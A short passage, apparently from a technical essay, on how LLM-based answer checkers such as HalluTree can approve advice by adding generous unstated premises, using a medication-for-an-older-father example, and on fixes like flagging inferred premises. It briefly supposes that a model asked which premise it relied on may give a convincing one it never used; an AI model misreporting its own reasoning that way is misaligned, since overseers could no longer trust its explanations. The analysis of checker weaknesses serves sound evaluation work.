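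A checker's guess can also be too generous. If the checker fills the gap in the migraine answer with "the father's doctor will monitor him closely", the advice looks more reasonable, and that premise may be true. But the answer didn't mention a doctor, and a family that follows the advice might not consult one.

HalluTree's prompts guard against this only in part. They require facts about the source's subject to come from the source, but they let the model add common knowledge, which nobody verifies. The model could treat "older adults generally tolerate drugs as well as younger ones" as common knowledge and use it to approve the advice, if the advice reached this stage at all. The prompt for the final judgement also includes "Don't be pedantic" and limits rejection to claims that are clearly refutable.

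A checker could mark every premise it adds, as Claimify does when it puts inferred details in brackets, and require evidence for each one. Readers would then know which parts of the argument came from the answerer. The checker could also ask a copy of the answerer which premise the answer relied on, although the copy might give one that sounds convincing but wasn't used in the original answer.
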